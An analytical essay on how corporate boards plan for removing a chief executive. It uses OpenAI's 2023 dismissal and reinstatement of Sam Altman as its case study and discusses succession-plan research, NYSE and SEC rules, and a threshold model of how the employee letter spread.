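# Succession and contingency planning for removing an AI company's chief executive

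## How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Succession planning means deciding in advance who will take over if the post falls vacant through retirement, illness, death or dismissal. Dismissal is the difficult case because the chief executive, staff, investors and business partners may fight it. A board that expects a fight needs to plan how to keep the chief executive out and the company operating under the board's authority.

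OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the best-known example of a company reversing its chief executive's removal. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. Late on 21 November the company announced a deal to bring him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and they gave way even though no court or shareholder vote had overruled them.

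### A nonprofit board with the last word

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise capital, and the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI said at the time that investors and employees could earn capped returns, but only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the nonprofit's mission might conflict.

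Investors therefore had no say in who sat on the board or whom it employed. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but still could not tell the company what to do, as Confino (2023) pointed out during the crisis. At an ordinary company, directors who dismiss a popular chief executive have to worry that shareholders will vote them out. OpenAI's directors did not, which made a dismissal easy to order but no easier to carry through, since investors without a vote could still apply pressure in other ways.

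OpenAI's board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, a co-founder who was president of OpenAI and chairman of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, who was chief scientist. The other three were independent directors, who held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

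Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had all left the board by mid-July, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, and nobody had replaced them. Six directors remained. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague by written consent, without a meeting or a warning. A majority was four, and Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for their own removal, so all four of the others had to agree.

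Questioned under oath in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he then sent the three independent directors, at their request, a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner gave the jury in a later trial similar reasons for the removal, describing "no one single cause" but a pattern that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

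### From Thursday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document from the trial record. That evening a co-founder texted Altman asking him to join a video call the next day. Axios' day-by-day record, *OpenAI chaos*, also puts the approach to Murati on the 16th, which would have given her about a day's notice of the job.

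At about noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, Altman learned on the call that he had been removed. Minutes later, at a separate surprise meeting, the directors removed Brockman from the board and as its chairman. He was to keep his job at the company, but he quit that night. OpenAI (2023) publicly announced that it had removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft found out about a minute before the public did. Accounts that date the removal to the 17th use the date of this announcement rather than that of the signatures, which came a day earlier.

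On Saturday 18 November Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. People were already discussing Altman's return. That weekend the directors held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company, about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The discussion ended almost immediately. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, first said the call was on Saturday, then said it was on "either" Saturday or Sunday.

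On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The directors decided against them and appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

The sources disagree about the order of what happened next. Axios lists Microsoft's hiring of Altman and Brockman under Sunday and Shear's appointment under Monday, but other accounts put Shear's appointment on Sunday and treat Microsoft's offer as a response to it. Text messages from the trial record support the second version. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, by Field's account, Altman was pressing Murati for news. She replied that the board wanted a new chief executive "in place tonight", identified Shear, and said she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo it. All of this happened within one night, and time zones may explain some of the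 confusion. The order matters because, if Microsoft made its offer after hearing of Shear, the board's choice of successor helped provoke the offer, and a different choice might have had a different result.

On Monday 20 November nearly all of OpenAI's 700-odd employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Dismissing Altman had required the votes of four directors, and Sutskever's reversal left three defending the decision.

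OpenAI announced a deal in principle for Altman's return under a new board just after 10pm Pacific time on Tuesday 21 November. It was already Wednesday on the east coast, which is probably why many accounts give the date as the 22nd. On 29 November, the company formally reinstated Altman as chief executive and Brockman as president, and said Microsoft would get a non-voting observer's seat on the board.

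Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board and D'Angelo stayed, as Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* reported. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, which Altman rejoined in March 2024. Sutskever left the company around the middle of that year to start another. OpenAI's *Our structure* still lists D'Angelo as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, with Taylor as chair.

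### What the law firm found

As part of the settlement, Altman agreed to an investigation. In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI did not publish the resulting report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that the public got a summary.

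According to that summary, which OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on "an abridged timeframe". They did not give key stakeholders advance notice, conduct a full inquiry, or give Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They believed that removing him would ease the company's internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

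WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but also that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board can be free to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, as is probably the case in most such dismissals. WilmerHale also found that the board's public statement of 17 November accurately described the decision and the reasons for it, though an accurate statement could still have given staff and partners too little information.

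There are reasons to treat the review with caution. The committee that commissioned it belonged to a board that existed because Altman had come back, and OpenAI chose what to put in the summary. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. Toner and McCauley plainly thought that something was missing. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

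Their complaint, though, was about Altman's conduct and accountability. The findings on speed, notice and inquiry are better supported, because they are backed by evidence from outside the review. The directors signed the dismissal on Thursday and announced it on Friday, giving Microsoft about a minute's warning. Sutskever admitted under oath that he had not checked the memo's allegations with several of the people named in it because it "didn't occur to" him.

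### Testimony from people with something to lose

For almost two years the public knew the inside story mainly through leaks, interviews and anonymous sources. More came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. A magistrate judge ruled that the dismissal was relevant to the case, so the participants had to answer questions about it under oath. Lawyers took Sutskever's deposition (sworn testimony given before trial) on 1 October 2025. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and jurors saw recorded testimony from Murati and Toner, among others. Altman testified in May.

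Musk lost the case on 18 May 2026, when a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The jury had heard 11 days of testimony and arguments and deliberated for less than two hours. Its role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk's side said it would appeal. Because the verdict was based on a missed deadline, it did not resolve whether Altman had been honest or whether the old board had shown good judgement. The trial is useful here because of the testimony and documents it made public.

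How far to trust that testimony is a harder question. Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and opposing lawyers test what they say, so it is better evidence than an anonymous quotation. Still, almost everyone who spoke had something at stake:

- Altman was defending his job a second time. Musk had asked the court to remove him and Brockman from their posts, as Ruwitch (2026) reported, and to have up to $150 billion paid into OpenAI's nonprofit.
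- Murati and Sutskever each run an AI company of their own now. Sutskever also holds a financial interest in OpenAI that has grown since he left, and he thought OpenAI was "probably" paying his legal fees.
- Toner and McCauley lost their board seats over the decision that they were describing.

Another weakness of Sutskever's account is that he gave it nearly two years after the events, and his memory had gaps. He could not recall what D'Angelo had said when asking for the memo, and he remembered how he had obtained some of its screenshots only after a lawyer prompted him. He was also vague about the month he had left OpenAI.

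Asked to assess the process that led to Altman's removal, Sutskever said that it "was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He was a member of that board, so he was also criticizing himself, which normally makes a witness more believable. But OpenAI's own lawyer asked the question, and the answer suited the company, in which Sutskever still had a financial interest. Taken alone, his answer would be fairly weak evidence. It is credible because WilmerHale had reached the same view earlier and because the dates support it. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for a year, but the removal itself was carried out in a rush.

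Messages and documents from the week itself are better evidence than recollections, at least about who knew what and when, but they still need careful reading. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts in the 14 hours from Sunday evening to Monday morning. Much of what the texts say about the board's thinking is Murati's account, written to the man the board had just dismissed, so they are better evidence of what she told him than of what the directors thought.

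### Three preparations

WilmerHale's findings on haste and lack of notice, and the turmoil over who was in charge, suggest three things the directors could have prepared before they signed anything.

One part of a contingency plan is a named successor, someone the board has chosen before the vacancy arises and who has agreed to serve. The directors made Murati interim chief executive on Friday but had replaced her with Shear by Monday, and it is doubtful that either fits that description. Another part is partner notice, which means telling major investors, suppliers or customers about the removal before it becomes public. The third is a communication plan, with statements, speakers and timings ready for explaining the decision to staff, partners and the public.

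## What makes a removal hold

Whether any of those preparations would have helped depends on what must happen after a board dismisses the chief executive. A removal is lawful if the directors have the power to order it and follow the company's rules. It is justified if the chief executive's conduct or the company's needs give them good enough reason. It holds if the chief executive stays out and the company keeps operating under the board's authority.

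OpenAI's removal of its chief executive did not hold, although it was lawful. Four of the six directors voted for it, and WilmerHale found that they had acted within their discretion. People still disagree about whether the removal was justified.

An unjustified removal can hold if the staff accept it and keep working, even when the board dismissed a capable chief executive out of spite. A board that is right to dismiss a fraudster may still lose the company if the staff adore the fraudster. A removal can also fail without the chief executive coming back. If OpenAI's directors had kept Altman out while nearly everyone else left for Microsoft, they would have kept control of a company with almost no staff.

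### Why a lawful order can collapse

Directors dismiss a chief executive by signing a document, but the dismissal takes effect only to the extent that other people act on it. Someone has to shut off the old chief executive's accounts, managers have to take instructions from the new one, engineers have to keep the service running, and customers have to keep paying.

Many of the people OpenAI's board depended on did not support its removal of Altman. By the night of 19 November, Murati, the board's interim chief executive, had by her own account already rehired him. According to Field, when Altman asked her in their texts that night whether D'Angelo knew this, she said yes. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) also described customers approaching two rivals, Anthropic and Cohere, in case the disorder continued.

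People decide whether to comply partly by guessing what everyone else will do. An engineer at OpenAI that weekend with no strong opinion about Altman would probably do best to stay if her colleagues stayed, because her job and shares would be safe and leaving alone would change nothing. If most of them left, she would be working at, and holding shares in, a company that had lost most of its staff. Her colleagues faced the same choice and were also trying to guess what she would do.

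The same people, with the same opinions of the chief executive, may all comply with a removal or hardly any may, depending on whether they expect others to comply. Legal authority helps because it normally creates that expectation. When a company announces a new chief executive, people assume that their colleagues will keep coming to work.

That assumption weakened quickly at OpenAI. Within hours of Friday's announcement, Brockman and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, had quit. Staff then began posting heart emojis on social media, which the Australian Computer Society reported as a signal that they would follow Altman to a new company. According to Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, the page for a 2026 podcast interview, people had already met at Altman's house on the morning after the dismissal and designed a backup company called "Phoenix".

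A lawful removal can still hold, depending on how many people would resist whatever happened and how many are waiting to see what others do.

### The employee letter

On Monday 20 November the staff put their threat in a letter that objected to how the directors had behaved. In a passage quoted by Silicon Republic, they wrote that the process used to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board had undermined the company, and that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* includes the letter's passage on the weekend's negotiations. OpenAI's executives had suggested that the directors resign in favour of a qualified board. Instead, the staff wrote, the directors had replaced Murati within two days, "against the best interests of the company".

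The signers then warned that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced their terms. They would go "imminently" unless the board appointed two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", reinstated Altman and Brockman, and every current director resigned. Sutskever signed, so he was demanding his own resignation. The staff did not get everything they asked for. Taylor joined the board, but Hurd did not, and D'Angelo kept his seat.

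Murati's name was first on the list, and the number of signatures rose all day. Tech Monitor took a count of 505 from a post by the journalist Kara Swisher. The published version carried 599 names, though by then the real total was probably nearer 700. The Decoder (2023) cited one employee, Lilian Weng, for a count of about 650 and another, Will Depue, for a later count of 730. The Irish Times reported that 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of the day.

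The letter was not wholly spontaneous. Before the public had heard of it, Altman asked Murati in the same overnight texts whether it was time to send it to the board, and she told him it "wouldn't matter".

Some people also signed under pressure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had not signed "despite pressure to do so". When Patel suggested that only about eight people had not signed, Aschenbrenner said only that there were not many, and that the most senior were Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike. The Monday night count leaves 23 people unaccounted for, some of whom may have been away.

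By Monday morning, Aschenbrenner agreed with the letter's main demand, thinking that the directors should probably resign because they had lost too much of the staff's trust. But he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board, although it did ask for two independent directors.

OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He told Patel that before his dismissal, a lawyer had questioned him about his team's loyalty to the company and about what he had been doing during the crisis. OpenAI told staff that he had leaked information, so his case does not prove that the company punished anyone for refusing to sign. But the list of signatories was published, and an employee might understandably not have wanted to be missing from it.

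### The share sale

Staff also had a large financial stake in the outcome. OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, an organised sale of employees' shares to investors. Shares in a private company do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees have few other ways to sell them.

The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading this sale, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages and might have closed the following month. Fortune (2023) noted that the investors had not yet sent the money, and called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned.

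The sale resumed when he returned. The Information reported that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more. Split evenly among 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, though holdings were surely very uneven and outside investors could sell too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the sale was complete by mid-February 2024, still at an $86 billion valuation. It is unknown whether Thrive would have gone ahead under a different chief executive, perhaps at a lower price.

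The money gave staff a reason to want Altman back, but also a reason not to carry out their threat to leave for Microsoft, because anyone who left could expect to lose the sale. Sohail, in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, summarised a Business Insider report in which current and former employees called the threat a bluff. Base salaries at OpenAI typically started at $300,000, plus shares worth $2 million over four years. Microsoft had agreed only verbally to match people's pay, and one employee doubted Microsoft would make up for the lost shares. Another said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft.

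These people made the claim after the crisis, when nobody could test it, and there is evidence against it. Brockman and the three researchers had resigned on Friday, before there was a letter to sign or a job offer from Microsoft. Staff also had options besides Microsoft. An investor told the Irish Times that rivals were "crawling all over" OpenAI's staff, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the salaries of its researchers.

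The Irish Times reported that on Monday the directors were prepared to test whether employees would really quit, but they made a deal on Tuesday before finding out. Far fewer than 747 people, or 97% of the staff, would probably have left, at least at first. But losing even a few dozen key people can put a research company in serious trouble.

### How a hundred signatures can become 770

A minority can lead everyone else to sign. Suppose a company has 770 employees, and 100 of them will sign a letter like this one whatever anyone else does. Another 300 will sign once a tenth of the staff (77 people) have, and the remaining 370 will sign once half (385 people) have.

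Suppose 100 of a company's 770 employees would sign a letter to the directors unprompted, another 300 would sign once more than 77 people had, and the remaining 370 would sign once more than 385 had. The first 100 signatures lead the 300 to sign, which brings the total to 400 and leads the last 370 to sign. The directors receive a unanimous letter, although only 13% of the staff would have signed it unprompted.

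Suppose 30 of those 100 are a little more cautious and also wait for 77 signatures. Only 70 people sign at the start, which is too few for anyone else to join. The board then faces an awkward protest instead of a mass walkout, even though opinion in the company has barely changed.

| Sign unconditionally | Sign once 77 have | Sign once 385 have | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 370 | 770 |
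| 70 | 330 | 370 | 70 |
| 100 | 280 | 390 | 380 |

In the last row the letter gets much further and then stalls, five signatures short of what the final group is waiting for.

Sociologists call this a threshold model. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. The dramatic result depends on how the thresholds are distributed. If there were 300 unconditional signers instead of 100, making 30 of them more cautious would not save the board.

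It also matters that people can see the running total, as OpenAI's staff roughly could because colleagues were posting it online. The example treats thresholds as fixed, but in the real week they moved. Microsoft's job offer, for instance, made signing less frightening. Some signatories, such as Sutskever, also had more influence than a new hire would. Farnam Street described his public message of regret as the moment that "changed everything".

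The biggest simplification is treating a signature on a letter as a resignation. Someone who signs once 385 colleagues have signed might not give up a salary until 700 have actually left. A board that counts every signature as a resignation is therefore likely to overestimate how many employees would leave.

The signature count doesn't prove that OpenAI's letter spread this way. A cascade could explain the rise from 505 to 747 within a day, but the count would have risen in much the same way if nearly everyone had wanted to sign from the start and some people heard about the letter later than others. The reports of pressure are better evidence, because someone who signs under pressure is reacting to the people who have already signed. Still, the reports come from a handful of people, and there is no way to tell how many of the 747 felt the same pressure.

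### What the directors expected, and what they would accept

Sutskever had not foreseen any of this. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer read him a line from a Wall Street Journal article saying that he had expected the employees to cheer. He said that he had not expected cheering, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way", and when asked why, he answered only, "That's what I thought".

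The admission is unflattering, and it fits WilmerHale's finding that the directors did not expect to destabilise the company. The mistake is surprising from a co-founder who had been thinking about the removal for at least a year. The three independent directors were unlikely to know the staff better.

A board that has misjudged its staff can still keep a chief executive out if it will accept enough damage. A remark by Toner started a dispute over how much damage OpenAI's directors would accept. In the letter, staff accused the board of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

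Sutskever confirmed the substance of Toner's remark under oath, and said she made it at a meeting between the board and the executive team after the dismissal. The executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

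Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, recounted an interview in which Toner said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her by warning that Sam Altman's dismissal might bring OpenAI down and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign immediately. She maintained that even the company's destruction might fit its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks) benefits humanity. But she also said, "Our goal in firing Sam was to strengthen OpenAI".

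A charity can believe that its purpose matters more than its survival without wanting to close. Sutskever accepted much the same principle, saying he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but his answer at that point was "definitely 'No'". So the two directors may have disagreed less about the principle than about whether the circumstances in November 2023 were anywhere near that extreme.

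Other evidence about the directors' limits is mixed. Murati texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits", but that was only her impression. Their call with Anthropic about a merger suggests that some of them could accept the end of OpenAI as an independent company. Sutskever could not, and by Monday he had changed sides. At the 2026 trial he said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune. Whatever the other directors had been willing to say about losing the company, they settled on Tuesday instead of going through with it.

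The remark probably hurt the four directors because it got back to the staff. To an engineer wondering whether to stay, it suggested that the directors might not protect the company, which was a reason to sign. Seeming indifferent to a threat can help in a negotiation, since there is little point in threatening to walk out on people who will let you go. But the directors would have done better to agree beforehand how much damage they could accept, and who would talk about it and to whom.

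### Did money and loyalty settle it?

Even if all of this is right, planning might not have made Altman's removal hold. Staff stood to lose fortunes, many of them admired him, and the investors wanted him back. If nearly every employee would have signed the letter regardless of what colleagues did, there was no cascade to prevent, and no successor or well-timed phone call would have changed the outcome.

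The money mattered. One employee in the Business Insider report said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake. This strongly supports the part of the objection about money and weakens the part about loyalty.

But an employee who cared mainly about the share sale had good reason to sign the letter and very little reason to leave, because leaving would have meant giving up the money. If the directors had been able to preserve the sale under a new chief executive, employees would have had less reason to sign, and their threat to quit would have been less believable.

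The directors could also have waited for the share sale to finish. They signed the dismissal on 16 November, and the sale was due to end in early December, so staff would have had their cash within a few weeks. But investors would have been buying at an $86 billion valuation while the directors secretly prepared to remove the chief executive, and those investors might well have sued afterwards. Telling Thrive first would have avoided that, but it would have let another party in on the secret. A plan could have dealt with the share sale, but both of these options carried substantial risks.

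Financial interest also poorly explains how some of the people involved behaved. Sutskever owned shares in OpenAI but testified that he had not been worried about losing them that weekend. He said he changed sides because he feared for the company, which would mean he was responding to what he expected other people to do. That is only his account, and staff had been pressing him to switch. Aschenbrenner, who thought the directors should go, later turned down shares worth close to $1 million rather than sign OpenAI's exit agreement, so his opinion of the board seems unlikely to have depended on a payout.

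Murati, too, criticized the directors' process, testifying that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). This criticism was convenient for her because she had her own part in the dismissal to explain, but it matches what the staff wrote at the time. The directors could also have improved their process, whereas they could not change how much people liked Altman.

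No plan could have prevented some of the opposition. Brockman would have left however well the directors had prepared, and the researchers who resigned on the first day probably would have too. If another 300 people felt as they did, the sceptic is right. If the number was closer to 100, and the rest were watching their colleagues and worrying about their shares, the directors might have won the rest over. The testimony and the employees' later accounts weakly support the smaller number, but nobody asked the staff in a way that would settle it.

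## Emergency succession plans and what research finds about them

Many boards already have an emergency succession plan, a written, board-approved document that sets out who takes over, and with what powers, if the company suddenly loses its chief executive. Directors usually write it with death or serious illness in mind.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Botch CEO Succession* compares two companies whose chief executives died unexpectedly. When Jai Nagarkatti of the life science company Sigma-Aldrich died in November 2010, the board announced his death and named the chief financial officer, Rakesh Sachdev, as his successor the next day. The directors could act that quickly because they had already worked out who should take over. Sachdev ran the company for five years until Merck bought it. When David Goldberg of the survey company SurveyMonkey died in May 2015, the board considered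 75 candidates and did not name a replacement until July. The man it chose lasted less than six months. SurveyMonkey's directors may just have chosen badly, and two cases cannot establish a pattern.

### What goes into a plan

Companies publish too little about their succession plans for a board to copy one. *CEO Succession Roulette* (Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li, 2022), a study of more than 3,000 changes of chief executive, found that public descriptions of these plans never named candidates or gave detailed timelines. Even so, the decisions a board would need to make are fairly clear.

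An emergency succession plan needs to state which events bring it into force and who decides that one has happened. A chief executive in a coma has not resigned, so someone must have the authority to hand the job to another person. The plan names a replacement, and preferably a reserve in case the first choice has left or refuses. It gives the replacement specific powers, such as signing contracts and spending up to a limit, and keeps other decisions, such as selling part of the company, for the board. It also sets the replacement's pay in advance, because the board would be in a weak position if it had to negotiate during an emergency. It lists first-day tasks, such as telling staff and lenders and transferring control of bank accounts and computer systems. The plan also needs a review date, since the people named in it may leave or fall out with the board.

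Investors have asked companies for succession plans that cover emergencies. In September 2009 LIUNA, a labourers' union whose pension funds own shares, filed a proposal at the grocery chain Whole Foods. According to *Examining the Impact of SEC Guidance Changes on CEO Succession Planning*, LIUNA asked the board to adopt a written policy and review it every year, to begin non-emergency planning at least three years before an expected change of chief executive, and to maintain an emergency plan. Whole Foods objected that publishing its succession planning would "result in competitive harm", according to *Changing of the Guards* (Cvijanović, Gantchev and Hwang, 2018), an earlier draft of the *Roulette* study.

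LIUNA was right to ask for both emergency and non-emergency plans. Non-emergency planning develops candidates over time. First Bancorp, a bank in the *Roulette* study, described working out which skills its future leaders would need, rating employees against them and coaching the most promising. Spencer Stuart, an executive search firm, says directors do this work with the sitting chief executive. An emergency plan has to provide someone who can start immediately. That person might be an experienced finance chief who doesn't want to keep the job and whom nobody would list among the company's future leaders.

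### When the chief executive is still alive and objects

A removal plan is an emergency succession plan extended to the case where the board dismisses a chief executive who may resist. An ordinary plan is designed for cases where nobody is competing with the successor. After a death, staff may doubt the new chief executive, but they cannot get the old one back. A dismissed chief executive, however, can call staff, talk to investors, accept a job elsewhere and offer to return.

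Much of an ordinary plan can fail when the board dismisses the chief executive. If the plan takes effect only on death or incapacity, the person it names has no clear authority after a dismissal, and the directors have to write new terms under pressure. The plan may assign first-day tasks to managers loyal to the departing chief executive. The chief executive may also have a copy of the plan and know whom the board will call first.

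The biggest weakness of an emergency succession plan is probably the person it names. Directors see a company's senior managers a few times a year, while the chief executive works with them daily, so directors naturally ask the chief executive who could step in. The chief executive is likely to name a trusted deputy, who would be an excellent choice after a heart attack but may well side against the board if it has just dismissed the chief executive.

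Succession planning in general depends heavily on the person being replaced. In the 2018 draft, Cvijanović and colleagues reported that more than two thirds of the plans in their sample relied on the departing chief executive's participation. In the later version, they found that the departing chief executive stayed on in another role, such as chairman, in 57% of all the changes covered. This helps when a chief executive retires, but after a contested dismissal it would keep the board's opponent inside the company.

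Even in easier cases, an emergency succession plan may not match what happens. In Corporate Board Member's *What CEO Exit Crisis?*, a director with 20 years on boards said that companies have "emergency names on a piece of paper", but that those names and reality "don't always line up".

### The rules for listed companies

The New York Stock Exchange requires the companies it lists to adopt and publish governance guidelines that address succession. Under the wording published in the Federal Register in September 2004, these should include policies on who takes over in an emergency or when the chief executive retires. The wording does not mention dismissal, though a board could reasonably treat a dismissal as an emergency.

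The exchange adopted the requirement in 2003, after the collapse of the energy company Enron exposed how little its directors had supervised its managers. O'Hare (2022) explains that it is a disclosure rule. Companies must address the subject, but the board decides the substance and need not justify a weak policy. The exchange can publicly reprimand a company that breaks its governance standards, but is unlikely to go further. Nasdaq, the main rival exchange, has no equivalent requirement, although many of its listed companies publish guidelines anyway.

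Cvijanović and colleagues found that the share of companies disclosing a succession plan rose from 8.8% in 2002 to 27.0% in 2004, but it is unclear how much the New York rule contributed. They found similar trends at companies listed on other exchanges, so the rule probably was not the main cause. Congress had also passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a broad corporate governance law, in 2002, and directors generally were under scrutiny after Enron.

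The other source of pressure is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of public companies. Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, but the company may leave out proposals about its ordinary business. Until 2009 the SEC's staff counted succession planning as ordinary business because it concerned hiring and dismissing employees. Posner's *SEC staff issues new SLB re shareholder proposals* describes how a staff bulletin reversed that position. The law firm Gibson Dunn noted that companies could still exclude a succession proposal that would micromanage them.

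With this change, SEC staff stopped companies from keeping the subject off the ballot, but a company whose shareholders never raised it had no new duty to write or disclose a plan. Some later accounts overstate the change. *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?* (Celentano and Mello, 2024) describes the SEC as "mandating the disclosure of CEO succession plans".

The pressure may since have weakened. On 12 February 2025 the SEC's staff issued guidance that Lewis and Foda (2025), in *Beyond the Pendulum*, describe as a swing back towards the interpretations of 2017 to 2020. According to Hunton's *SEC Staff Issues New Guidance on Shareholder Proposals with SLB 14M*, the staff now ask whether an issue is significant to the particular company and apply the micromanagement exception more broadly. Both changes could make a detailed succession proposal easier for a company to exclude.

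These rules don't apply to private companies. The standards in the NYSE manual apply to "companies listed on the Exchange", and the SEC's rule on shareholder proposals covers companies with public shareholders. OpenAI had no listed shares in 2023. An AI company that sold shares to the public would be subject to the SEC's rule, and also to the NYSE's standards if it listed there rather than on Nasdaq. A private AI company's board plans for succession only if its directors want to or its investors insist.

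### How many boards have a plan

In a May 2024 survey of 247 directors of American public companies, the National Association of Corporate Directors found that 71% had identified an interim chief executive for an emergency and 75% had discussed long-term succession in the past year (*Succession Planning, Emerging Technologies Top of Mind for Public Company Directors*).

Only 45% of the directors Spencer Stuart surveyed said they had an emergency succession plan, with 58% saying so at public companies and 25% at private ones. The overall figure is lower than NACD's, probably in part because Spencer Stuart asked about a plan instead of a person, and choosing a person is easier than writing down their powers and first-day tasks. Spencer Stuart has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises boards on succession, but there is no obvious reason this would exaggerate the gap between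 public and private companies. The 25% figure is more relevant to most AI start-ups, although "private company" also covers many family firms.

Boards' actions when a chief executive leaves are better evidence of succession planning than directors' survey answers. In *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, David Larcker, Brian Tayan and Edward Watts examined 1,399 chief executive departures from American public companies between 2017 and 2021. In a third of cases, the board had no permanent successor to announce. Where the signs that the chief executive had been pushed out were strongest, boards named permanent and interim successors about equally often. So boards were often unprepared even when they had chosen the timing of the departure.

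### Do companies with plans have calmer handovers?

*CEO Succession Roulette* is one of the few studies to measure succession plans directly. Cvijanović and colleagues studied 3,280 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2010 at companies in the main Standard & Poor's share indexes. About 900 were forced, meaning the board brought about the departure.

The researchers looked for plans by searching companies' annual filings to shareholders for phrases such as "succession planning" near words such as "chief executive", then reading the passages. They counted a change of chief executive as planned only if the company had disclosed a plan at least a year earlier and referred to it when describing the change. Just 12.9% of the changes qualified.

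Companies with plans tend to be larger and older, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore estimated each company's likelihood of having a plan from characteristics such as its size, its age and the independence of its board. They matched companies that had plans with similar companies that did not, in the same industry and with a change of chief executive in the same year. This gave them 427 planned changes and 1,103 others. The differences were much the same with and without the matching:

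| Outcome | Average for all changes | Difference with a plan, full sample | Difference with a plan, matched sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive forced out | 28% | 6.6 points lower | 5.6 points lower |
| Successor replaced within a year | 20% | 7.1 points lower | 8.1 points lower |
| Other top executives replaced within two years | 55% | 7.5 points lower | 10.0 points lower |

The reduction in forced departures is substantial, at about a quarter of the average rate. The study treats successors replaced within a year as interim chief executives. In the new chief executive's first year, annualised volatility (a measure of how much the share price moves) was 0.048 lower at companies with plans; the average at companies without them was 0.52. New chief executives at companies with plans also stayed roughly 11% longer.

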